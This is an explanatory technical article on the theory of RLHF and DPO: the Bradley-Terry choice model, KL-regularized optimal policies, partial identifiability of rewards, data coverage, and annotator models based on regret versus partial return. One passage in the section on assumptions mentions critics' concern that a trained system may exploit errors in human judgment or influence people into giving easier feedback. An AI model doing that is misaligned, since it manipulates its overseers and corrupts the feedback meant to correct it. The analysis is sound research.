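# Theoretical tensions in RLHF: what preference data can and cannot support

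## What does RLHF assume about preference data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward, a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, so RLHF uses comparisons instead. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their picks, and training then pushes the system toward outputs that the second model rates highly.

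*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to large neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Their annotators, the people who compare outputs to supply training data, watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose between them. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people recognize easily but would struggle to specify in a formula. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and their three-stage procedure became standard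 for language models.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people have written. The result is the reference model, π_ref, which assigns a probability π_ref(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x.

Developers sample several responses to each prompt and ask an annotator to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled the pairs together as separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they trained on all the pairs from each prompt together.

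The reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives each response one number. To connect those numbers with choices, the method needs a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It states that an annotator picks y over y' with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Developers fit r by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

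L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the response that won the comparison, y_l is the one that lost, and E is the average over the data.

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy and written π, learns to produce responses with high reward. It maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the KL weight λ (β in many papers) sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

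In practice a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a good policy, but the exact optimum has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this distribution π\*. A little algebra turns the objective for one prompt into λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

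To illustrate the formulas, suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of vaccines for a ten-year-old. Response A uses an analogy with wanted posters, and response B is more exact but harder to follow. If we consider only these two responses, suppose the reference model produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. In 100 comparisons, annotators choose A 75 times.

If the reward model gave both responses the same score, the average loss would be 0.693. If it scored A higher by 2, the loss would be 0.627. The loss is lowest, at 0.562, when the gap is log 3, about 1.10, because σ(1.10) = 0.75. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit exactly as well as 6.10 and 5.

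The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B, which are 1 to 4, by exp(1.10/λ). At λ = 1 the multiplier is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the policy produces A 43% of the time. At λ = 0.5 the multiplier is 9 and A's share rises to 69%. At λ = 0.1 the multiplier is 59,049 and A appears more than 99.9% of the time, even though annotators chose B one time in four. So the final mix of answers depends not only on the annotators' comparisons but also on the reference model's odds and the developer's choice of λ.

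### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimal policy also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the awkward term λ log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

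L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(λ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − λ log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The KL constraint enters through the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025), so the formula has no explicit penalty term. In the vaccine example with λ = 0.5, the loss is smallest when the odds of A are nine times the reference model's odds, since half of log 9 is log 3. This again gives the policy that produces A 69% of the time.

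The agreement holds in the ideal case of ample data and a model flexible enough to fit it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys results on what happens outside that case. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it needs data covering the whole range of responses a policy might produce. Reinforcement learning can generate new responses during training, so it needs good coverage only around the best policy. These differences concern optimization. Both methods use the same Bradley-Terry model of how people choose, so any problem with that model affects both.

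### Preference data in current training

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, describes post-training as aimed at the values in a written constitution. It also reports that Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its training text. These documents show that a leading developer still uses preference data, but not how much of the model's behavior comes from it or whether a person or another model made each comparison.

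In AI feedback, a language model compares the responses, often under a written rubric. If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward to those comparisons, the mathematics is the same as for human comparisons, but the questions about the annotator become questions about the judging model and whoever wrote the rubric. Verifiable rewards are a bigger departure because training needs no comparisons and no theory of choice. Instead, a program checks the answer, such as by running unit tests on code or checking the final number in a calculation. The check must still measure the right thing, and no such check exists for tact or for the best way to explain vaccines to a child.

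### Three goals under one name

Whether preference data are good enough depends on what they are for, and "alignment" can name at least three different goals.

A model may be meant to serve its user's interests. Ouyang and colleagues aimed for something close to this, the user's intention, but their annotators were not the users and had to infer the intention from the prompt alone. Even if the users themselves were the annotators, it would still be unclear what the model should aim for. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their choices show), ideal preferences (roughly, what they would choose on reflection), interests and values. A user who keeps picking flattering answers reveals a preference for flattery, but may be worse off for getting it.

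A model may also be meant to serve a group fairly. Even if every annotator knew their own interests perfectly, somebody would still have to decide how much each person's interests count. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that a model should always follow the average annotator's preferences. They suggested that a developer may want to give more weight to annotators from a minority group when the text disproportionately affects that group. They also thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

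The remaining goal is to answer truthfully and well. Annotators' preferences don't determine whether a statement is true, and Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness separately from preference. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. In that study, training on preferences went along with more truthful answers. But the procedure also shows that preference and truthfulness can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The same people, judging the same kind of response, would likely choose differently under the two sets of instructions.

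### The assumptions

Getting from recorded choices to a policy that meets any of these goals takes five assumptions.

RLHF assumes that a stable reward lies behind each choice. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response to a prompt one fixed score, regardless of which response it is compared with or when the annotator sees it. So if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at exactly 6 to 1. Raheja and Pochhi note that real preferences sometimes run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, typically because a different quality of the responses decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern. The model also cannot represent an annotator who finds two responses impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues let their annotators give that answer and then left those pairs out of the data.

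Choices also have to follow the logistic curve σ, which makes mistakes common between responses with similar rewards and very rare between responses with very different rewards. Christiano and colleagues already rejected this in 2017. They argued that people slip at some constant rate however obvious the answer is, so they assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. This adjustment changes the rewards inferred from the same answers. In the vaccine example, a 75% share for A now implies a reward gap of 1.25 instead of the plain model's 1.10, and at λ = 0.5 the optimal policy produces A 75% of the time instead of 69%.

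Third, RLHF assumes that one reward can represent all the annotators. The 75 votes for A might come from people who each choose A three times in four, or from a group in which three quarters always want the analogy and the rest always want precision. The fitted reward is the same in both cases. When annotators differ, fitting one reward to all of them becomes a form of voting. In simple cases it is equivalent to the Borda count, which ranks options by their average pairwise win rate.

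Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the annotators predicted those annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of annotators left out of training with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that much of the fitted reward was common to the group. But the group was about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI had selected partly for their agreement with its own researchers. For reasons of cost, most comparisons had only one annotator, so most of the data could not reveal disagreement.

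RLHF also assumes that annotators answer honestly. The loss treats each recorded choice as a report of what the annotator thinks. It has no term for annotators who rush because they are paid per task, or who exaggerate a preference to pull a shared model toward what they want.

Finally, RLHF assumes that people's preferences reflect what the developer wants. Even if every earlier assumption held and the reward were recovered perfectly, it could still be the wrong target. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate in which critics of RLHF worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment, or to influence people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. InstructGPT showed a milder problem when it sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims.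 The annotators may have come to favor responses that hedged, which the reward model then learned to score highly.

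## Can comparisons reveal one person's reward function?

An annotator who fits RLHF's theory of choice exactly attaches a fixed utility to every response and errs only as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Even if she answers as many questions as the developer likes, her choices may fit more than one reward function. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it down to a known set of alternatives. Comparisons usually make a reward function only partially identifiable.

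### When ambiguity is harmless

A developer doesn't always need the exact reward. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best, so a developer who only wants the best action can use data that don't determine the reward's scale. But the scale matters if the developer has to weigh the reward against a cost.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general test. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that would produce the same data as the true one also gives the same result when used for the intended purpose. If the results differ, more data of the same kind cannot settle which is right. Formally, let f(R) be the data that a reward R would generate with unlimited sampling, and g(R) the result of using it, such as an optimal policy. The data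 suffice when f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every pair of rewards.

### Clips and complete runs

Skalse and colleagues apply the test to agents that act over many steps, like the simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues trained. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and lands in a state s', and the reward R(s, a, s') may depend on all three. A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of one, such as a short clip. The return G is the sum of the rewards, each discounted by one more factor of γ than the one before. The annotator picks the first of two trajectories with probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where the choice sharpness β measures how strongly the difference in return affects her choice.

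If she compares all possible fragments and the developer knows β, her choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which contains no steps and so has a return of zero. If she prefers the step with probability P, its reward must be (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)). The proof needs the empty fragment to fix the zero point of the reward, but a person can't watch an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much ambiguity returns when clips have a minimum length.

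Comparisons of complete trajectories can't identify a single reward function, because potential shaping can move reward between steps without changing the total. Suppose a robot walks from the hall through the kitchen to the study, and each room has a number called its potential: 0 for the hall, 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the study. Shaping adds the potential of the room the robot enters to each step's reward and subtracts the potential of the room it leaves. The robot gains 5 on entering the kitchen and loses 5 on leaving it, so the total reward stays the same. With discounting, the added term is γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, and over a complete run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, every run shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes.

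Two rewards related in this way credit steps differently but have the same optimal policies, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Comparisons of complete runs also don't determine the reward of any step that no run can reach, which doesn't matter as long as those steps stay unreachable. So noisy comparisons of either kind provide enough information to find an optimal policy in the environment where the developer collected them.

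### Order without strength

These results depend on the annotator making mistakes. Under logistic noise, the reward gap between two options can be calculated from how often she chooses the better one. At β = 1, choosing it 60% of the time corresponds to a gap of 0.41, and 90% to a gap of 2.20. An annotator who never erred would choose the better option 100% of the time in both cases, so her choices would provide only ordinal information (which option is better), not cardinal information (by how much).

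Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of fragments are strictly less informative than noisy ones, by an amount that depends on the environment. In some environments, the annotator can reveal the relative sizes of rewards by comparing sums. For example, if she is indifferent between one step of one kind and two consecutive steps of another, the single step must be worth 1 + γ times as much as each of the others. In other environments no such comparison is available, and any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero fits her choices equally well.

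Knowing how a person ranks outcomes is enough when every action has a certain outcome and nothing else has to be weighed, since the agent can take the action with the best outcome. It may not be enough under uncertainty. Suppose someone asks a model which of two medicines is causing a rash. The model can refer the person to a pharmacist, or it can name one medicine and be right half the time. Let a correct answer have utility 1 and a wrong one utility 0. If the referral has utility 0.8, it beats the guess, whose expected utility is 0.5. If the referral has utility 0.3, the guess is better. In both cases the annotator ranks the correct answer first, the referral second and the wrong answer last, so even noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes cannot determine whether the model should refer or guess.

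An infallible annotator could still reveal how strong her preferences are by choosing between gambles. The developer could vary the chance that the guess is correct until she had no preference between the guess and the referral. If that happened at 80%, the referral would be worth 0.8 on a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a correct one is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries over complete runs determine the reward up to shaping, unreachable steps and a positive scale factor. This result follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility. But the standard procedure asks annotators to compare finished responses, so any information about the strength of their preferences has to come from noise in their choices.

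That source is fragile because it requires the win rate for each pair, which takes many comparisons of the same two responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair. A reward model therefore has to estimate preference strength by generalizing across similar pairs, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model generalizes and whether the assumptions about noise are right.

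### Scores from a language model's reward

A language model's response can be treated as one action, because the text so far fully determines the state. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this simplification. In this setting, comparisons reveal only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so they determine the reward only up to a constant c(x) for each prompt x.

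The constant has no effect on the KL-regularized policy, so the ambiguity is harmless when the reward is used to derive that policy. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x) multiplies every term π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) by exp(c(x)/λ). It also multiplies the normalizing constant Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts. A response that scores 6 on a tax question isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a request for a poem, because adding 10 to all the poem scores would fit the annotator's choices just as well. A developer who uses the reward model to find the prompts a system handles worst, or to discard training examples below a fixed score, is therefore relying on differences that the annotator's choices don't establish. Comparing two systems' average scores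 on the same prompts is safe, since any constant added to a prompt's scores raises both averages equally.

Training can also force trade-offs between prompts, and the right choice depends on how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine that model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B polishes two other answers, improving each by 0.2. If one network can't learn all three improvements, B wins on two of the three prompts even though A is far better. They prove that no algorithm given only the direction of each preference can pick the best feasible model in every case. As evidence that such conflicts arise, they tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Overfitting or mistaken labels could produce the same pattern, so the figure doesn't measure how often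 prompts compete.

In theory, this theorem does not apply to our noisy annotator, because we can calculate the gaps from her win rates. But in practice, a gap of 100 is too large to measure this way. At β = 1, she would make one mistake in about 10^43 comparisons. Even with a gap of 20, she would make one mistake in almost 500 million, so both improvements would win every time in any real dataset.

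Comparisons also cannot determine the scale of the reward unless the developer knows β. Suppose the annotator chooses response A over B 73.1% of the time. If β = 1, the utility gap is 1, because σ(1) = 0.731. If she is noisier, with β = 0.5, the gap must be 2. Doubling all her utilities and halving β would leave her choice probabilities unchanged, so more comparisons would not reveal the scale.

This ambiguity changes the policy when a developer balances reward against a KL penalty. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and λ = 1, the policy produces A 73.1% of the time when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88.1% of the time when it is higher by 2. The size of the gap would not matter to someone who only wanted the better response.

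The formula for the policy contains the reward only as r/λ, so halving λ has the same effect as doubling every reward gap. A developer who tunes λ by inspecting the outputs may therefore correct for an unknown β without realizing it. This works if β is the same everywhere. If the annotator is precise about arithmetic and erratic about poetry, the fitted gaps will be too large for arithmetic relative to poetry, and no single λ can correct for both.

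### Changed environments

A reward that works in training may fail when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that this failure can be severe when the data reveal only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Demonstrations are such data, because a demonstrator chooses actions by their expected results.

Suppose pressing a button turns a light green half the time and red half the time, and the data show that a press is worth 0 on average. Green could be worth 1 and red −1, or the reverse. In a new environment where the button turns the light green 90% of the time, a press is worth 0.8 if green is the good outcome and −0.8 if red is. The difference can also be arbitrarily large. If green is worth 125 and red −125, a press is still worth 0 in the old environment but 100 in the new one. In general, if an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any number,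 some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that expected value in the new environment.

This theorem does not cover comparisons of trajectories. The annotator sees which color came up, so her choices distinguish green from red. Potential shaping is also harmless, because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The remaining problem is that comparisons do not constrain the reward for steps that could not occur during training but can occur afterwards. When those steps occur, the agent's behavior depends on how the reward model happens to generalize.

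The theorem may matter more for language models that act through tools. If annotators compare two commands before seeing what either does, they can only judge each by its expected result. Their choices then have the same limitation as demonstrations, and a change in how the tools behave could make the learned reward misleading. This problem doesn't arise if the true reward depends only on the situation and the action, but people usually care about what a command does.

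### Responses missing from the data

Unlimited data would include every possible response, but real comparisons mostly involve responses the reference model was likely to produce. Coverage is how well the data represent the responses the trained policy will produce.

Low reward error doesn't ensure good behavior when training moves the policy toward responses that were too rare to affect the error much. For example, nearly all responses to a prompt might have a true reward of 0, while one has a true reward of −5 but is scored at +5 by the reward model. The reference model produces that response once in 10,000 times. If the reward model is perfect everywhere else, its mean squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.01. At λ = 0.5, training multiplies the bad response's odds by exp(5/0.5), or about 22,000, so the policy produces it 69% of the time. The average true reward falls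 from about 0 to −3.4.

The KL penalty doesn't rule this out. In the example, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 5.7. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the divergence can exceed 25 during reinforcement learning, citing experiments by Bai and colleagues. At a divergence of 25, the trained model's responses are, on a geometric average, about 70 billion times more likely than under the starting model, so few of them would have appeared in a dataset sampled from the starting model.

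Song and colleagues quantify this dependence. Let ε be the mean squared reward error on the reference model's responses, and let C be the largest factor by which any policy under consideration raises a response's probability above the reference model's. The policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C√ε. For RLHF with a separate reward model, C only has to cover policies reasonably close to the reference model. If the learned rewards lie between −R' and R', the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 2R'/λ. But Song and colleagues stress that C can still be enormous when the divergence is bounded, as the example above illustrates.

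DPO needs wider coverage because its loss does not control how much probability goes to responses outside the data. Suppose the reference model produces two responses and never a third. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in the data, so it is still minimized if each has 90.5% of its ideal probability and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third, unjudged response. At λ = 1, this corresponds to a reward error of 0.1 on each observed response. At λ = 0.1, the same reward error would send 63% of the probability to the unseen response. The error shifts the rewards of both observed responses equally, which is harmless in a separate reward model, but in DPO the size of the shift determines how much probability goes to the unseen response.

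The KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never produces the third response. Song and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that DPO can do arbitrarily badly without full coverage. Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice the guarantee is extremely weak rather than absent.

More comparisons do not necessarily solve the problem if they come from the same skewed distribution. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are linear in known features. They show that the usual estimate converges to the true reward along the directions that the comparisons cover. But however many comparisons there are, in some cases the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1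 on average. A pessimistic estimate, which marks down responses that are poorly represented in the data, avoids this failure if the data cover the best policy's responses well enough. Its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

Song and colleagues tested a simpler precaution called HyPO, which is DPO plus a KL penalty measured on responses the model produces during training. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. This is consistent with their theory, although a divergence of 49 still leaves the policy far from its data.

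Models can sometimes generalize correctly to responses that nobody compared. If reward rises steadily with clarity, comparisons between poor and average explanations can show that an excellent one would be better still. Song and colleagues construct a case where DPO, given the right features, can make an unseen best response more likely while making both responses in the data less likely. But if the better explanations in the data also happened to be longer, a model could learn to favor length instead of clarity.

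### Planning for every compatible reward

Most reward-learning methods pick one reward that fits the data and optimize it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the data. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the intended use. This improves on a yes-or-no test of ambiguity because it measures how much loss the ambiguity could cause.

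In the medicine example, suppose the developer knows only that the referral is worth something between 0 and 1. Always guessing and always referring could each lose up to 0.5 compared with the better option. Choosing between them by a coin toss loses at most 0.25 on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. If further questions showed that the referral was worth more than 0.5, the developer would know to refer every time, so the uninformativeness would drop to zero even though the referral's exact utility remained unknown.

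The same reasoning applies to an unknown noise scale. In the earlier example, where A is chosen 73.1% of the time, suppose the true gap is between 1 and 2, with λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities. A policy built for a gap of 1 would lose up to 0.083 in the KL-regularized objective, and one built for a gap of 2 would lose up to 0.067. The robust policy produces A 81% of the time and loses at most 0.019. Robustness helps a lot here because the range of possible gaps is narrow. Without a known upper limit on the gap, extreme possibilities would dominate the calculation.

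This is a sound way to handle ambiguity, but it is not yet a practical training method for language models. The difficulty of the worst-case calculation depends on the application, and the set of rewards compatible with a large preference dataset is hard even to describe. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, is for the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another, and their experiment is a proof of concept. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the set, which may not hold if the annotator doesn't choose by the assumed rule.

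### Collecting signals of strength

When the worst case is unacceptable, the developer needs different data. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two data sources each resolve some ambiguity that the other leaves open, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. Direct evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another is an obvious candidate to combine with ordinary comparisons.

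Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one response with another. Money gives the gaps on different prompts a common unit, so the amounts can be used to weigh a medical correction against better style without fixing each prompt's constant. Five annotators valued more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Some of that advantage may come from units, since ordinary comparisons don't tie the scale of the reward to money. The payments were also hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to the annotator.

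In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the extra questions by using signals developers may already have, such as how quickly an annotator answered. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but some annotators are quicker than others. ResponseRank therefore groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and uses only the order of the signals within each group. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds on one comparison and 2.3 seconds on another, training encourages a larger reward gap for the first. The method also ranks every comparison's reward gap above a fixed gap of zero, which pushes the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

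In simulations with known utilities and informative response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset of real language-model comparisons with four annotations per pair, response times did not help, possibly because they included time spent on other questions. Asking annotators whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points and allowed the method to match the Bradley-Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs.

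Agreement among annotators, the signal that succeeded, can't come from a single person. Four people may agree because the difference between the responses is large, or because they all share a mild preference. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model ranks the better response first, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned how strong anyone's preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a complete ranking of preference strengths would, under reasonable assumptions, determine utility up to a linear transformation. That would settle the relative sizes of the utility gaps between responses, but the developer would still have to choose how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference model.

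## Do people choose in the way the model assumes?

A developer can infer an annotator's reward function from her comparisons only if the developer knows how she turns rewards into choices. If she follows one rule and the developer assumes another, more comparisons make the estimate more precise without making it right. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it doesn't match the process that produced the data.

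### Judging rewards or judging decisions

The usual model assumes that annotators compare clips of an agent's behavior by partial return, the sum of the rewards collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge clips by regret instead, meaning how far the behavior fell short of the best available.

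Let V(s) be the total reward an agent would collect from state s if it acted optimally from then on. When every action has a certain outcome, a clip that starts in s and ends in s' has

regret = V(s) − (partial return + V(s')).

Choices still follow the logistic curve σ, but an annotator who judges regret picks the first of two clips with probability σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Arriving is worth 50, every earlier move costs 1, and there is one coin worth 1. The best plan is to drive straight there, for a total of 46. In clip A, the van makes two moves toward the destination. It collects −2 and ends three moves away, with 48 still available, so its regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. In clip B, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up the coin. It collects −1 and ends seven moves away, with 44 still available, so its regret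 is 3. An annotator who judges partial return chooses B 73% of the time, while one who judges regret chooses A 95% of the time.

Fitting the partial-return model to the second annotator's choices implies that clip A collected 3 more than clip B, when it really collected 1 less. This error can be harmless because, when outcomes are certain, the negative regret of each step is its reward after potential shaping with V as the potential, and shaping preserves the optimal policies. But the reward model must be flexible enough to represent V, and a model that scores only moves and coins is not, because it cannot credit the van for getting closer.

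The two rules agree about finished responses to the same prompt. Both responses start from the same point and nothing follows either of them, so regret and reward differ only by a constant that cancels when the responses are compared. The rules can disagree when a conversation continues after the response, or when a language model acts as an agent over many steps.

### What partial return leaves undetermined

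Knox and colleagues also ask which rule a developer should want annotators to follow. They prove that if an annotator chooses by regret, her choices between all possible clips of a given length determine which policies are optimal, whether or not she makes mistakes. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips she ranks highest show which actions are best. Choices based on partial return lack this guarantee in three situations.

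The model's assumption about how people choose can fail even when the annotator never errs. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and refusing it is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. An annotator who judges by partial return ranks winning first, refusing second and losing last in both cases. An annotator who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and prefers refusing when the prize is 9, even to a clip where the gamble wins.

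The same failure can occur without randomness. If a direct exit carries a penalty of 10 and a detour takes two steps, the detour is better when each step carries a penalty of 4 and worse when each carries a penalty of 6. Comparisons of single steps give the same result in both cases, because 4 and 6 are both less than 10.

Partial return can also fail when a task can end at different times, even if the annotator's choices are noisy. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the partial return of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no choice changes. But if the reward for each step is −1, the van should reach its destination quickly, whereas if it is +1, the van should never arrive. A clip in which the task ends early can resolve this ambiguity, because the remaining steps earn exactly zero. Knox and colleagues collected extra comparisons of this kind to help the partial-return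 model. Without them, the model learned rewards that led to worse driving than random moves.

Finally, single-step clips cannot reveal the discount factor γ. Suppose an assistant can answer at once for a reward of 6, or ask a clarifying question for 0 now and 10 on the next turn. Asking is worth 5 if γ = 0.5, so the assistant should answer, but 9 if γ = 0.9, so it should ask. An annotator who compares only the first turns by partial return favors the immediate answer in both cases. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the developer already knows γ.

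To see which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game much like the example and analyzed 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicted choices better than partial return but still not very well, since a loss of 0.57 means the model typically gave the annotator's choice a probability of only about 57%. Both models learned rewards that produced near-optimal driving from large samples, but the regret model did so more often from small ones.

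Judging by regret is also harder for the annotator, who has to recognize good behavior and disregard luck. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route in their game hard to work out. An annotator would have more trouble judging an expert whose actions she doesn't understand.

### Teaching people the assumed rule

A developer could also train annotators to choose in the way the model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of influencing people's choices in the delivery game, randomly assigning people to groups.

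One experiment displayed each clip's partial return or regret while people chose, without telling them to use it. Another taught people to calculate one of these quantities through practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

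| Intervention | People per group | Closer fit to partial return? | Closer fit to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores | 39 partial return, 43 regret, 42 control | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Question wording | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. One group again saw the question about decision-making, and another saw a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question shifted people significantly toward its intended model. The new question was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, including the effect of luck, but it shifted people significantly toward the regret model instead.

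Displaying scores is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that RLHF is meant to learn. The other two methods are practical, but the evidence for them is weaker. The statistical tests treat each choice as independent, although about ten people made all the choices in each group. The trained groups also saw reworded questions, so their results don't isolate the effect of training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks: 19 of 49 in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In that training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

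Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these interventions change how a person expresses her reward function without changing the function itself. That is plausible in the game, where everyone had learned the same scores for coins and destinations. The same utilities can support different answers to different questions. In a lottery, for example, a person prefers the clip with the winning ticket when asked about outcomes, but may prefer the clip where nobody buys a ticket when asked about decisions. The wording changes what her answer measures, which improves the data if the developer fits the model that matches the question. Collecting both kinds of answer would be more informative still, since together they show that she prefers winning to losing and whether she thinks the ticket is worth its price.

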